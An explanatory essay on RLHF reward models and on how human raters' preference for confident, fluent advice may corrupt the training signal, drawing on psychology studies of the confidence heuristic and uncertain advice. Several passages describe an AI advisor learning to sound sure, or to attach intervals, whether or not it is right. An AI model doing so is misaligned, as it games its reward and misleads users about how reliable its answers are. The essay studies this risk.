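# Human preference for confident, fluent advice as a corrupted training signal

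## How human ratings train an AI advisor, and what they should measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the developer adjusts the system to produce more of the kind of answer people picked. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and developers still use it, among other methods, to shape how AI assistants talk.

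Much of what people want from AI assistants is advice, meaning a claim or recommendation that someone must decide whether to believe or act on. "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and "What is the capital of Mauritania?" are both requests for advice. The advisor may be a person or a machine, and the listener is whoever judges or uses the advice. In AI training, some listeners are raters, who score answers so that a developer can train on the scores, and others are users, who rely on the answers. Users also act as raters when they click a thumbs-up button.

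Listeners often cannot tell whether advice is right when they hear it, but they can always tell how the advisor puts it. Expressed confidence is how sure an advisor sounds or says it is, whatever it privately believes. Psychologists have found that listeners tend to take it as a sign of knowledge. If raters do the same, training on their choices will reward advice for sounding confident as well as for being right.

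### From two answers to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on RLHF, shows how a large model at this stage completes the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and facts about the calendar. A model with further training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Developers get part of the way there by training the model to imitate good answers, then continue the training with RLHF.

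The best-known early account of training on human ratings is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Customers had typed most of the prompts into an early version of the system. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and ranking nine yields 36. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

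The raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Two raters comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some early projects let raters mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but then kept only which answer they preferred.

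The developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. The developer ties the numbers to the choices with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. In training, the developer starts from the choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable, by minimising −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the pairs. If the reward model puts the winner half a point ahead, the formula gives the observed choice a probability of 62% and the penalty is 0.47. If the model puts the winner half a point behind, the probability falls to 38% and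 the penalty rises to 0.97, so training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. If raters prefer answer a to answer b three times out of four, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as a measure of how good an answer is. More important here, the formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects r only by influencing which answer raters pick.

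In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm alters the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts for this, with no human labels on any of them. By this stage the raters have gone home and the reward model stands in for them. Because a language model can drift a long way in pursuit of score, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's answers became less like those of the version before RLHF. In simplified form, the training maximised

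r(answer) − β · log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before)

where β sets how short the leash is.

Training on human ratings worked, in that raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ratings also carried some information about accuracy. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Summarising is a favourable case, though, because raters can check a summary by reading the source. Raters comparing two explanations of a drug interaction have nothing on the screen to check them against.

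Developers have since added training that rewards models for passing tests in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. For many other tasks, they have one AI model judge another's answers. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process, and reports that the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown outside the companies, although leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Everyday advice about health, money or what to do next mostly has no automatic test, so training for it still depends on the preferences of people or AI models.

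### Calibration, and three ways to be overconfident

A good training signal would reward an advisor for being right and for being calibrated. No advisor is right about everything, so a listener deciding how much weight to put on a claim needs to know how likely it is to be true. An advisor is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true. It is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy.

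Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates with examples from a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five questions right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who believes she got the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. The third kind, overprecision, is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. These ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

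Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for advice, because an advisor gives the listener one claim with some degree of certainty. It seldom claims to be better than other advisors, and it does not report its total score. Overprecision also seems the most persistent of the three kinds. Overestimation and overplacement reverse depending on task difficulty. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the opposite. Changing how researchers ask the question changes the size of overprecision, but Moore and Healy found no method that reversed it.

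The distinction between overestimation and overprecision disappears when a person answers one question and states a probability of being right. Somebody who is 95% sure that absinthe is a precious stone is too sure of her knowledge and also overestimates how well she will do on that question. Most tests of AI confidence work question by question, so they cannot separate the two, and "overconfidence" can describe both.

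### Scoring confidence when the answers are known

Suppose two advisors answer the same long list of questions and each gets 70% right, but Advisor A always states 70% confidence and Advisor B always states 99%. They have the same accuracy, but they get different Brier scores, a measure proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950 in which lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

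| Advisor | Stated confidence | Score when right (70% of questions) | Score when wrong (30% of questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.21 |
| B | 99% | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.99² = 0.9801 | 0.294 |

A is the better advisor, though both are right equally often. Because B claims near-certainty, it gains a little on each question it gets right and loses a lot on each one it gets wrong. An advisor who gave the same answers with 50% confidence in each would average 0.25, which is better than B's average.

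If an advisor is right with probability p and states q, its average score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term depends only on how often the advisor is right. The second is the squared gap between the stated and true probabilities, so exaggeration always worsens the average score, which is best only when q equals p. Scores on which an advisor does best on average by stating its true probability are called proper scoring rules.

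A listener may want more than calibration. A's constant 70% is honest, but it doesn't help the listener find the 30% of answers that are wrong. Another advisor might say "90%" on half the questions and be right on 90% of those, and say "50%" on the other half and be right on 50% of those. This advisor is also perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time overall, but its average Brier score of 0.17 is better than A's because it knows which of its answers to doubt.

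### What a rater can see

All of this requires knowing the outcomes, and a rater comparing two answers usually doesn't. Knowing one outcome wouldn't help much either. Both advisors get seven questions out of ten right, and on any question they both get right, B's "99%" scores better than A's "70%". Raters in RLHF judge one pair of answers at a time, but overconfidence shows only over many answers.

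So the rater falls back on cues, which are visible features of an answer that seem to go with being right. These might include a firm tone, a clear structure, technical vocabulary, length, or the absence of "I think". Using such cues is reasonable. If advisors who know more tend to sound surer, for example, then expressed confidence carries information, and a rater who ignored it would choose worse.

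Raters' choices become a less reliable measure of good advice when a developer trains on them. This follows from Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A firm tone may be a sign of knowledge in people who have no particular reason to fake it. But training reinforces any change to a language model that raises the reward r, and a firmer tone may be easier to produce than a better answer.

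Not every flaw in human ratings is dangerous, because random errors, or noise, average out with enough data. Say raters would pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, but one click in five lands on the answer they didn't mean to choose. The better answer then wins 62% of comparisons instead of 70%. The reward model gives it a smaller lead, but more data will still settle the ordering. A corrupted signal, by contrast, departs from what it is meant to measure in a consistent direction. If raters lean towards the more confident-sounding of two equally accurate answers, a million more comparisons will only teach the reward model that preference more precisely.

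*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the programs that grade AI answers to problems with known solutions, calls an error random when it does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic when it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model in training can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but it cannot learn to exploit a random one. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) gives the example of a grading program that never accepted an answer off by one when the true value was below 10,000, and always accepted it at or above 10,000, because it tolerated errors of a fixed proportion. Summarising earlier experiments, the same paper reports that the outcome of training depends on the pattern of a checker's errors, not on the overall error rate. Human raters are less regular than a program, but the reward model that developers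 fit to their choices is a program, and it turns a tendency among raters into a fixed rule that a language model can learn to satisfy.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters' inconsistency ran in particular directions in two sets of ratings of the kind used in RLHF. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise should have left the averages roughly unchanged. This evidence concerns judgments of harm, so it bears on confident advice only by analogy.

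Disagreement among raters can also reflect real differences in judgment rather than noise or a shared bias. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that when experts rated AI answers on mental health, their agreement on one factor, boundaries, was 0.087 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none. A label with so little agreement mostly depends on which expert gave it. The usual remedy is to average the experts' ratings, but here that produces a number that matches no expert's judgment.

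Textbooks already treat raters' preference for confidence as a familiar problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert raters. Lambert warns that preference data can give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident, and too little to being accurate or suitably unsure. These warnings show that practitioners expect the bias, but not how large it is or whether it persists when raters know the subject, have time to look things up, or see an answer that expresses doubt well. The evidence also has to establish which cues raters reward.

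## Why listeners take certainty for knowledge

One cue raters might reward is expressed confidence. Long before chatbots were trained, psychologists found that people judge how much an advisor knows by how confident the advisor appears. They call this the confidence heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves people from weighing all the evidence and gives a decent answer often enough to be worth using.

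### The advisor students would rather hire

By the 1990s there were established formulas, such as the Brier score, for grading people who forecast in probabilities. *Good Probabilistic Forecasters* (Yates, Price and colleagues, 1996) examined how "consumers", the people who receive forecasts, grade forecasters, and found that their grades differed reliably from the formal ones. Yates and colleagues also suggested that consumers prefer forecasters who make extreme judgments, close to 0% or 100%, although exaggeration worsens a formal score.

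Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, tested this suggestion in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the extreme advisor was overconfident, much like the choice between Advisor A, who always said 70%, and Advisor B, who always said 99%. Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three experiments. According to Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone taught, the advisors judged 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

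In Price and Stone's second and third experiments, the advisors' confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were. In the third, the students tended to credit the more confident advisor with more "categorically correct" judgments, meaning judgments that fell on the right side of 50%. Greater confidence doesn't raise that count. If a stock rises, an advisor who gave it a 65% chance of rising and one who gave it 95% were both categorically correct.

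Both impressions correlated with the students' preferences. This suggests that they preferred the bold advisor because they thought he was better informed, not simply because they enjoyed bold advice. If raters make the same inference, telling them to choose the more accurate answer won't remove the bias, because they already think they are doing so. But the correlation has another possible explanation, since a student who liked one advisor for some other reason might also have credited him with more knowledge.

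Some preference for extreme forecasts is sensible, because when they are accurate, listeners can tell which claims to rely on. But the students in Price and Stone's study preferred extreme forecasts that were inaccurate. Keren and Teigen's *Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?* (2001) described a similar tendency among people without training in probability and called it a preference for definitive predictions. People with this preference may not dislike every form of doubt, since later experiments by Gaertig and Simmons found that listeners accept some kinds of uncertainty quite readily.

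Psychologists study how people use advice with a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which one person, the judge, hears advice and then makes the decision alone. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) used it to study trust, confidence and expertise. Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) compared five factors that might lead a judge to use advice on a question with a demonstrably right answer. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) reports that only confidence predicted whether the judge used the advice. It also cites work from the 1990s in which confidence most swayed people who lacked expertise themselves, and in which groups gave too much weight to their most confident member even when that member was wrong.

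Studies give mixed evidence on which listeners resist this bias. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers see a moderately confident advisor as more expert than a highly confident one, except when the situation itself is highly certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students with a higher "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking, leaned more towards the overconfident advisor, as did students who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism. Both findings can be true, since someone can enjoy thinking without stopping to question a first impression. But a developer could not count on removing the bias by hiring raters who like hard problems.

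### When the inference is sound

The confidence heuristic can be good reasoning. Suppose that half of all advisors on some subject are informed, and that informed advisors sound sure 80% of the time and uninformed ones 40% of the time. Out of 200 advisors, 80 informed and 40 uninformed ones will sound sure. The chance that a sure-sounding advisor is informed is therefore 80 in 120, or about 67%, compared with 50% for advisors overall.

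Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(informed | sounds sure) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

Suppose 80 of 100 informed advisors sound sure, compared with 40 of 100 uninformed ones. A sure tone then doubles the odds that an advisor is informed, from 1:1 to 2:1, because informed advisors sound sure twice as often. The size of this change depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Hesitation is also evidence, since only 20 of the 80 advisors who sound unsure, or 25%, are informed.

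An uninformed advisor who wants the listener's trust therefore gains a lot by sounding sure. The table below shows what happens to the cue as uninformed advisors learn to do this, while informed advisors keep sounding sure 80% of the time.

| How often uninformed advisors sound sure | Chance that a sure-sounding advisor is informed | Chance that a hesitant advisor is informed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
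| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 67% |

At 80%, a listener learns nothing from an advisor's tone, and at 90%, hesitation is a better sign of knowledge than confidence. A listener who expects a lot of bluffing would be right to trust a moderately confident advisor more than a highly confident one, as Palmeira and Heath's reflective thinkers did, though perhaps for different reasons.

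A listener who learned the habit when the first row was true will keep believing that a sure-sounding advisor has a 67% chance of being informed, even after the real figure has dropped to 50%. The listener will also hear 80% of advisors sound sure, up from 60%, and can't detect the change from a single conversation.

The heuristic can also mislead when informed advisors are rare. If only one advisor in ten is informed and the rates are as in the first row, a sure tone raises the chance that an advisor is informed from 10% to 18%. The tone is still useful evidence, but more than four in five of the advisors who sound sure don't know the subject.

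The same calculation applies to single answers, with "right" in place of "informed". When a rater compares two answers from the same AI system, choosing the firmer answer favours the correct one if the system sounds surer when it is right than when it is wrong. If the firmness of its wording varies only by chance, the firmer answer is no more likely to be correct than the other.

The economists Thomas and McFadyen (1995), whose argument Pulford and colleagues set out, formally modelled the conditions under which the heuristic works. In their model, two people want the same outcome but have different information. Suppose two friends are choosing between two restaurants. Both would most like to eat at the better one, but would rather eat together at the worse one than end up apart. One has heard detailed reports about both restaurants, and the other knows nothing. If each speaks as confidently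 as they feel, and the less confident friend defers to the other, they will usually end up at the better restaurant without needing to explain their reasons. Thomas and McFadyen proved that this is an efficient way to share information.

The proof holds only if people share interests and express confidence in proportion to what they know. Pulford and colleagues give a used-car dealer as the exception to the first condition. The dealer may well know more about the car than the customer, but the customer has good reason to discount his assurances. An AI advisor can break the second condition without having a dealer's motives, if its training rewarded a confident tone whether or not the answer was right.

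### Whether confidence follows the evidence

Price and Stone set each advisor's confidence themselves, so their experiments can't show whether confidence normally comes from knowledge. Pulford and colleagues gave pairs of people unequal evidence and let them talk, to test whether knowledge produces confidence and whether that confidence persuades.

In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs. Each partner had a computer-generated likeness of a suspect, like those police make from a witness's description, and both looked at the same nine photographs. On the critical trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none. Neither could see the other's likeness. They could talk for up to two minutes before each chose a face. The researchers paid them 40p each if both picked the right face, 20p each if both picked the same wrong face, and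 nothing if they chose differently. These payments gave the partners the shared interests that Thomas and McFadyen's model requires.

Students with strong evidence reported an average confidence of 70 out of 100, against 57 for students with weak evidence. The pairs agreed on the face that the strong evidence pointed to in 61% of trials and on some other face in 32%. People working alone with only the weak likeness chose the right face 7% of the time, while students with the same weak likenesses chose it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. The better-informed partners did slightly worse than people working alone with the same evidence, choosing the right face 66% of the time rather than 73%.

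Partners discussing faces could point to features such as ears and eyebrows, so they could persuade each other with reasons as well as with confidence. The second experiment, with 82 students, gave partners less to discuss. They had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. One partner saw a target close in size to one of the two shapes, and the other saw a target halfway between them. Pairs agreed on the better-supported answer in 86% of trials and on the other answer in 8%. The reported effect was very large, with the two averages almost four standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 3.9).

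The 86% figure overstates how much persuading went on. Pulford and colleagues counted every agreement on the better-supported answer as a success for the partner with strong evidence, but with only two shapes to choose from, the other partner would often have picked that shape anyway. People working alone chose it 53% of the time with weak evidence and 90.5% of the time with strong evidence. Two such people who never spoke would both choose it about 48% of the time and disagree about as often. Talking raised agreement on the better answer from roughly 48% to 86%, a large improvement, but this doesn't mean the partner with strong evidence persuaded a doubtful partner 86% of the time. The first experiment gives a cleaner measure of persuasion, because people with weak evidence almost never found the right face by themselves.

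None of the personality traits measured in the first two experiments, including assertiveness, predicted who persuaded whom. In the third, however, with 78 students and the same shapes, students with weak evidence got their way more often if they were more dominant or less open to experience. Evidence still mattered far more overall, but a forceful manner could sometimes compensate when it was weak.

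The third experiment also tested whether people need to see and hear each other. Half of the pairs sat face to face, and half exchanged instant messages from separate rooms. The researchers expected messaging to work less well because it carries no facial expression, gesture or tone of voice, but they found no significant difference. Across both groups, pairs agreed on the better-supported answer in 85% of trials and on the other answer in 10%.

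The partner with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of trials, so going first was a fair sign of knowing more. But students who tended to go first also tended to get their way, and the correlation was about as strong when their evidence was weak (0.43) as when it was strong (0.40). Listeners seem to have responded to the cue whether or not the speaker had strong evidence. These correlations cannot show that going first is what persuaded listeners.

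In these experiments, anyone who bluffed a partner into the wrong answer would have lost money too, so the results support the heuristic only where people have no reason to bluff. Pulford and colleagues leave open whether it works the same way when people are partly competing.

### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

An advisor can express certainty by saying "I'm certain" or only through manner. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues tested whether listeners treat the two differently. They counted volume, speed of speech, posture and eye contact as manner.

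In the first experiment, 444 people recruited online chose a partner for a task guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Their joint score would affect their chances in a $50 prize draw. One group read what two candidates had said about a practice round. The confident man said he had done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious man said he had probably scored below average. The other group watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident man stretched his arms over the chairs beside him and spoke firmly, while the cautious man looked down and spoke softly.

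The two kinds of confidence worked about equally well at first. Of those who read the statements, 68% chose the confident man, as did 69% of those who watched the videos. After the researchers revealed that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of readers chose the cautious man, while 67% of viewers still chose the confident one. The same split appeared when women played the candidates, and again when students met the candidates in person.

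Tenney and colleagues explain the difference by "plausible deniability". A man who said he had beaten almost everyone was plainly wrong, while one who stretched his arms over the furniture had made no claim about his score. In another experiment, both candidates insisted, after hearing their poor results, that they had never been confident. The man who had shown confidence only in his manner averaged 3.6 on a six-point scale of believability, compared with 2.3 for the man who had put it into words.

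A further experiment shows that the important difference is whether listeners can connect the confidence to a claim. When they could, a confident manner did less to protect a speaker after poor scores. All the participants watched the same videos, in which one man nodded briskly as he answered questions on a tablet and another hesitated. The researchers told some participants that the men were doing the emotion task and the rest that they were rating products online. After the poor scores came out, the share choosing the brisk man fell from 83% to 47% in the first group, but only from 77% to 63% in the second.

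The candidates in these experiments made, or appeared to make, claims about how well they had done rather than giving advice. The last experiment came closer to advice. In it, 302 students played managers and judged two advisors from five-second video clips. One advisor was confident about both of his recommendations, and the other was confident about only one. Before learning how the recommendations turned out, 83% of the students who watched with sound thought the more confident advisor was better at the job. The figure was 71% among students who heard the same clips and also read how confident each advisor said he was, and 73% among students who watched without sound and so could not hear the recommendations.

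An advisor who communicates only in text can express confidence through words but not through voice or posture. Tenney and colleagues' first experiment suggests that this is little disadvantage while nobody knows the outcome, because written claims won over as many people as the videos did. Raters choosing between two AI answers usually don't know the outcome either.

Text can sound sure without any explicit claim of confidence. In Pulford and colleagues' study, messaging partners seldom discussed how confident they were. The better-informed partner typically just suggested an answer, and the other went along. A plain statement such as "It's Nouakchott" can work the same way, because it leaves the listener to assume that the advisor is sure. In these pairs, a partner's readiness to suggest an answer was somewhat informative, since those with weak evidence tended to hold back. A chatbot that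 answers nearly every question without hesitating gives the listener no such clue.

Text may also convey confidence through its manner. An orderly explanation in technical language, with no "I think" in it, can seem authoritative without stating a level of confidence that anyone could later check. Tenney and colleagues did not test writing style, but their explanation implies that a reader who found a mistake would blame an advisor who wrote this way less than one who wrote "I'm 100% certain".

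## Which expressions of doubt cost an advisor

If listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge, an advisor who admits doubt should lose some of their trust. Experiments suggest that listeners do punish some expressions of doubt, but they accept others and even prefer a few of them to certainty. These results only partly support the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's earlier claim that people and organisations do not want an unbiased view of uncertainty, which *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) cites as conventional wisdom. If he were entirely right, training on human ratings would push an AI advisor to hide its doubts however well it expressed them.

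### A hesitant advisor and uncertain advice

A friend who says "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" is expressing doubt about himself. If he says "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win," his advice is uncertain, but he may be entirely sure of that figure. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two kinds of doubt in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants.

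In the first six studies, people recruited online predicted basketball or baseball games on the day of play and earned more if they were right. Each game came with advice from a different person. The advice was always good because Gaertig and Simmons took it from well-calibrated betting markets. For each game they varied whether the advice was certain and, in all but one study, separately varied whether the advisor began with "I am not sure but". Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

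*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an academic's blog post, reports that advisors who said "I am not sure" got much lower ratings and advisors who said "I am very confident" got higher ones, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But uncertainty in the advice itself did not lower ratings. Participants rated a range of scores no lower than a single score. They rated both "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" and "about a 57% chance" above "The Chicago Cubs will win the game", and they rated "I am X% confident" as highly as a certain prediction. Participants were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice when they made their own predictions.

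The exception was "probably". Participants rated "The Cubs will probably win" lower than "The Cubs will win", but they did not mark advisors down for saying that the Cubs were "more likely" to win, which means nearly the same thing. Perhaps "probably" sounds like an advisor backing away from a claim, while "more likely" sounds like a comparison of two teams, but the studies did not test this.

In two further studies, participants chose between an advisor who gave a certain prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. About five in six chose the approximate chance, 82.4% when Advisor 2 gave it and 83.8% when Advisor 1 did.

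People may be more receptive to uncertain advice about sport because everyone knows that the favourite can lose. An advisor who says a team "will win" is claiming something nobody could know, and the blog post suggests that predictions made with 100% certainty may lack credibility for this reason. In a laboratory study in the same series, participants preferred uncertain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher.

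### Advice with a margin of error

The 2018 studies mostly measured what people thought of advice. Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), focused on whether people used it, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Each participant first made a prediction, such as the total points in an American football game, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two of the studies, a human advisor. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the answer, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points.

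In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's, and earned a bonus if the one they submitted was close. Two studies instead let them revise their prediction, and measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (advisor's prediction − first prediction)

The table shows how often participants chose the advisor's forecast over their own or, in entries marked "weight", how far they moved towards it. Someone who first predicts 50 points, sees a forecast of 45 and settles on 48 has moved two of the five points, a weight of 0.4.

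| Study | What participants predicted | Best guess only | With an interval | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| 2 | Basketball | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| 3 | Basketball | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| 4 | Baseball | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| 5 | Baseball | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| 6 | Baseball | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| 7 | Baseball | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
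| 8 | American football | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| 9 | American football | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| 10 | American football | weight 0.30 | weight 0.32 | No |
| 11 | COVID-19 deaths | weight 0.48 | weight 0.52 | Yes |
| 12 | Other people's preferences | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) | Yes |

The interval helped slightly in 11 of the 12 studies. Across the sports studies, it made people about three percentage points more likely to choose the advisor's forecast. In Study 4, it made them about one point less likely to do so, a difference well within what chance would produce. Participants in that study had to guess the number of hits in a baseball game without knowing how many are normal, and about one in seven made extreme guesses. In the later baseball studies, Gaertig and Simmons first showed participants the totals from recent games.

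These studies show that stating a margin of error does not put people off, and usually persuades a few more of them. They do not show that people prefer an honest interval to false certainty, because nobody in the comparison group saw a forecast presented as certain. That group saw the advisor's "best prediction", which already implies that the answer may be different.

Intervals also made bad forecasts more persuasive. In Study 7, some participants received good forecasts and others received forecasts to which the researchers had added random errors. Participants followed the good forecasts more often, but adding an interval had about the same effect on both kinds. In Study 12, a 75% interval and a wider 95% interval were equally persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that listeners may mainly value the sign that an advisor has thought about uncertainty. If so, an advisor could gain trust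 by attaching intervals to its answers whether or not the intervals were accurate, and raters who favored intervals would not be rewarding calibration.

Some of the gain came from listeners using the interval to check whether their own guess was plausible. In the COVID-19 study, people whose first guess fell outside the model's interval gave the model's forecast a weight of 0.56 if they saw the interval and 0.49 if they didn't. Among people whose guess fell inside it, seeing the interval lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37. They may have taken it as permission to keep their own answer. Trust probably accounted for some of the gain too, because participants in Study 12 rated the same best guess as more accurate when it came with an interval (about 5.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 without one).

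### Trust in a number and trust in its source

A listener can trust a number less without thinking less of the person who gave it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that looked for this effect. Participants read a short text that gave a number alone, with numerical uncertainty or with verbal uncertainty. They then rated how uncertain and reliable the number seemed and how trustworthy the writers were.

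Both kinds of uncertainty made the number seem less certain, as they should. In an analysis of about 1,100 people, the version they read accounted for about 20% of the variation in how uncertain they thought the number was. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* reports that numerical uncertainty had this effect without reducing trust in the source. This is close to ideal for an advisor, because listeners adjust their belief in the claim and still trust the person who made it.

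Verbal uncertainty had less consistent effects. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies conducted during the pandemic, the first with 10,519 participants. In both studies, telling people that uncertainty existed without saying how much reduced their trust in the information more than giving a range did. It reduced trust in the source only in the first. Kerr and colleagues therefore advise against replacing a known range with a general statement such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

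Advisors can also be unsure about the quality of their evidence. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on this kind of doubt, with 6,489 participants. In the first, people in Britain read that an estimated 8 in every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, because experts disagreed or because data were lacking. Across the experiments, people trusted the figure less, and used it less in their decisions, when they read that the evidence was weak or of unknown quality, and giving a reason for the uncertainty made no difference.

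Some of that lost trust is appropriate, since weak evidence deserves less. But people who read that the evidence was strong responded much like people who read nothing about its quality. Listeners seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, so an advisor with weak evidence can keep their trust by not saying that it is weak.

### Doubt about oneself and chance in the world

The difference between doubt about one's own knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) and chance in the world (aleatory uncertainty) may help explain why "I'm not sure" counts against an advisor when "a 57% chance" doesn't. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) illustrates this difference with President Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama called it a 55/45 situation. Bin Laden either was there or wasn't, and better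 intelligence could have settled the matter. Whether the raid would succeed also depended on luck, such as whether the equipment worked on the night, and no intelligence report could have removed that uncertainty.

People tend to say "I am 90% sure" about their own knowledge and "I think there's a 90% chance" about events that could turn out either way. Listeners more often associate "I am 80% sure" with the speaker's state of mind and with reasons specific to the case, such as how two teams match up. They more often associate "an 80% chance" with how frequently something happens, such as how many times one team has beaten the other. "I'm not sure" therefore points to a gap in the advisor's knowledge, which a better advisor might not have. "A 57% chance" describes the game, and a listener may think that any good advisor would say something similar.

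If this explanation is right, listeners should judge the same wording differently depending on whether they think anyone could know the answer. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) tested this in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, a set of conference slides. In one study, 199 people judged estimates of the total points scored in a basketball game, made either by people who had watched the game three days earlier or by people who planned to watch it that night. Both groups of participants saw the same estimates, which went from exactly 203 points to anywhere between 140 and 260. For the past game, participants thought better of people who gave narrower estimates. For the coming game, they preferred estimates that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

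Other studies in the slides had similar results. In one, 299 people compared a financial advisor who said an investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years with one who said $5,000 to $7,000, and made similar comparisons for building contractors' bids and climate projections. The more random and less knowable people thought the outcome was, the more they favoured the range (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43). In another study, 700 people chose among candidates for a job as a stock trader. They were more likely to choose candidates who gave ranges when charts made the share price look random. A conference presentation is weaker evidence than a published paper, but the basketball study tests the idea directly.

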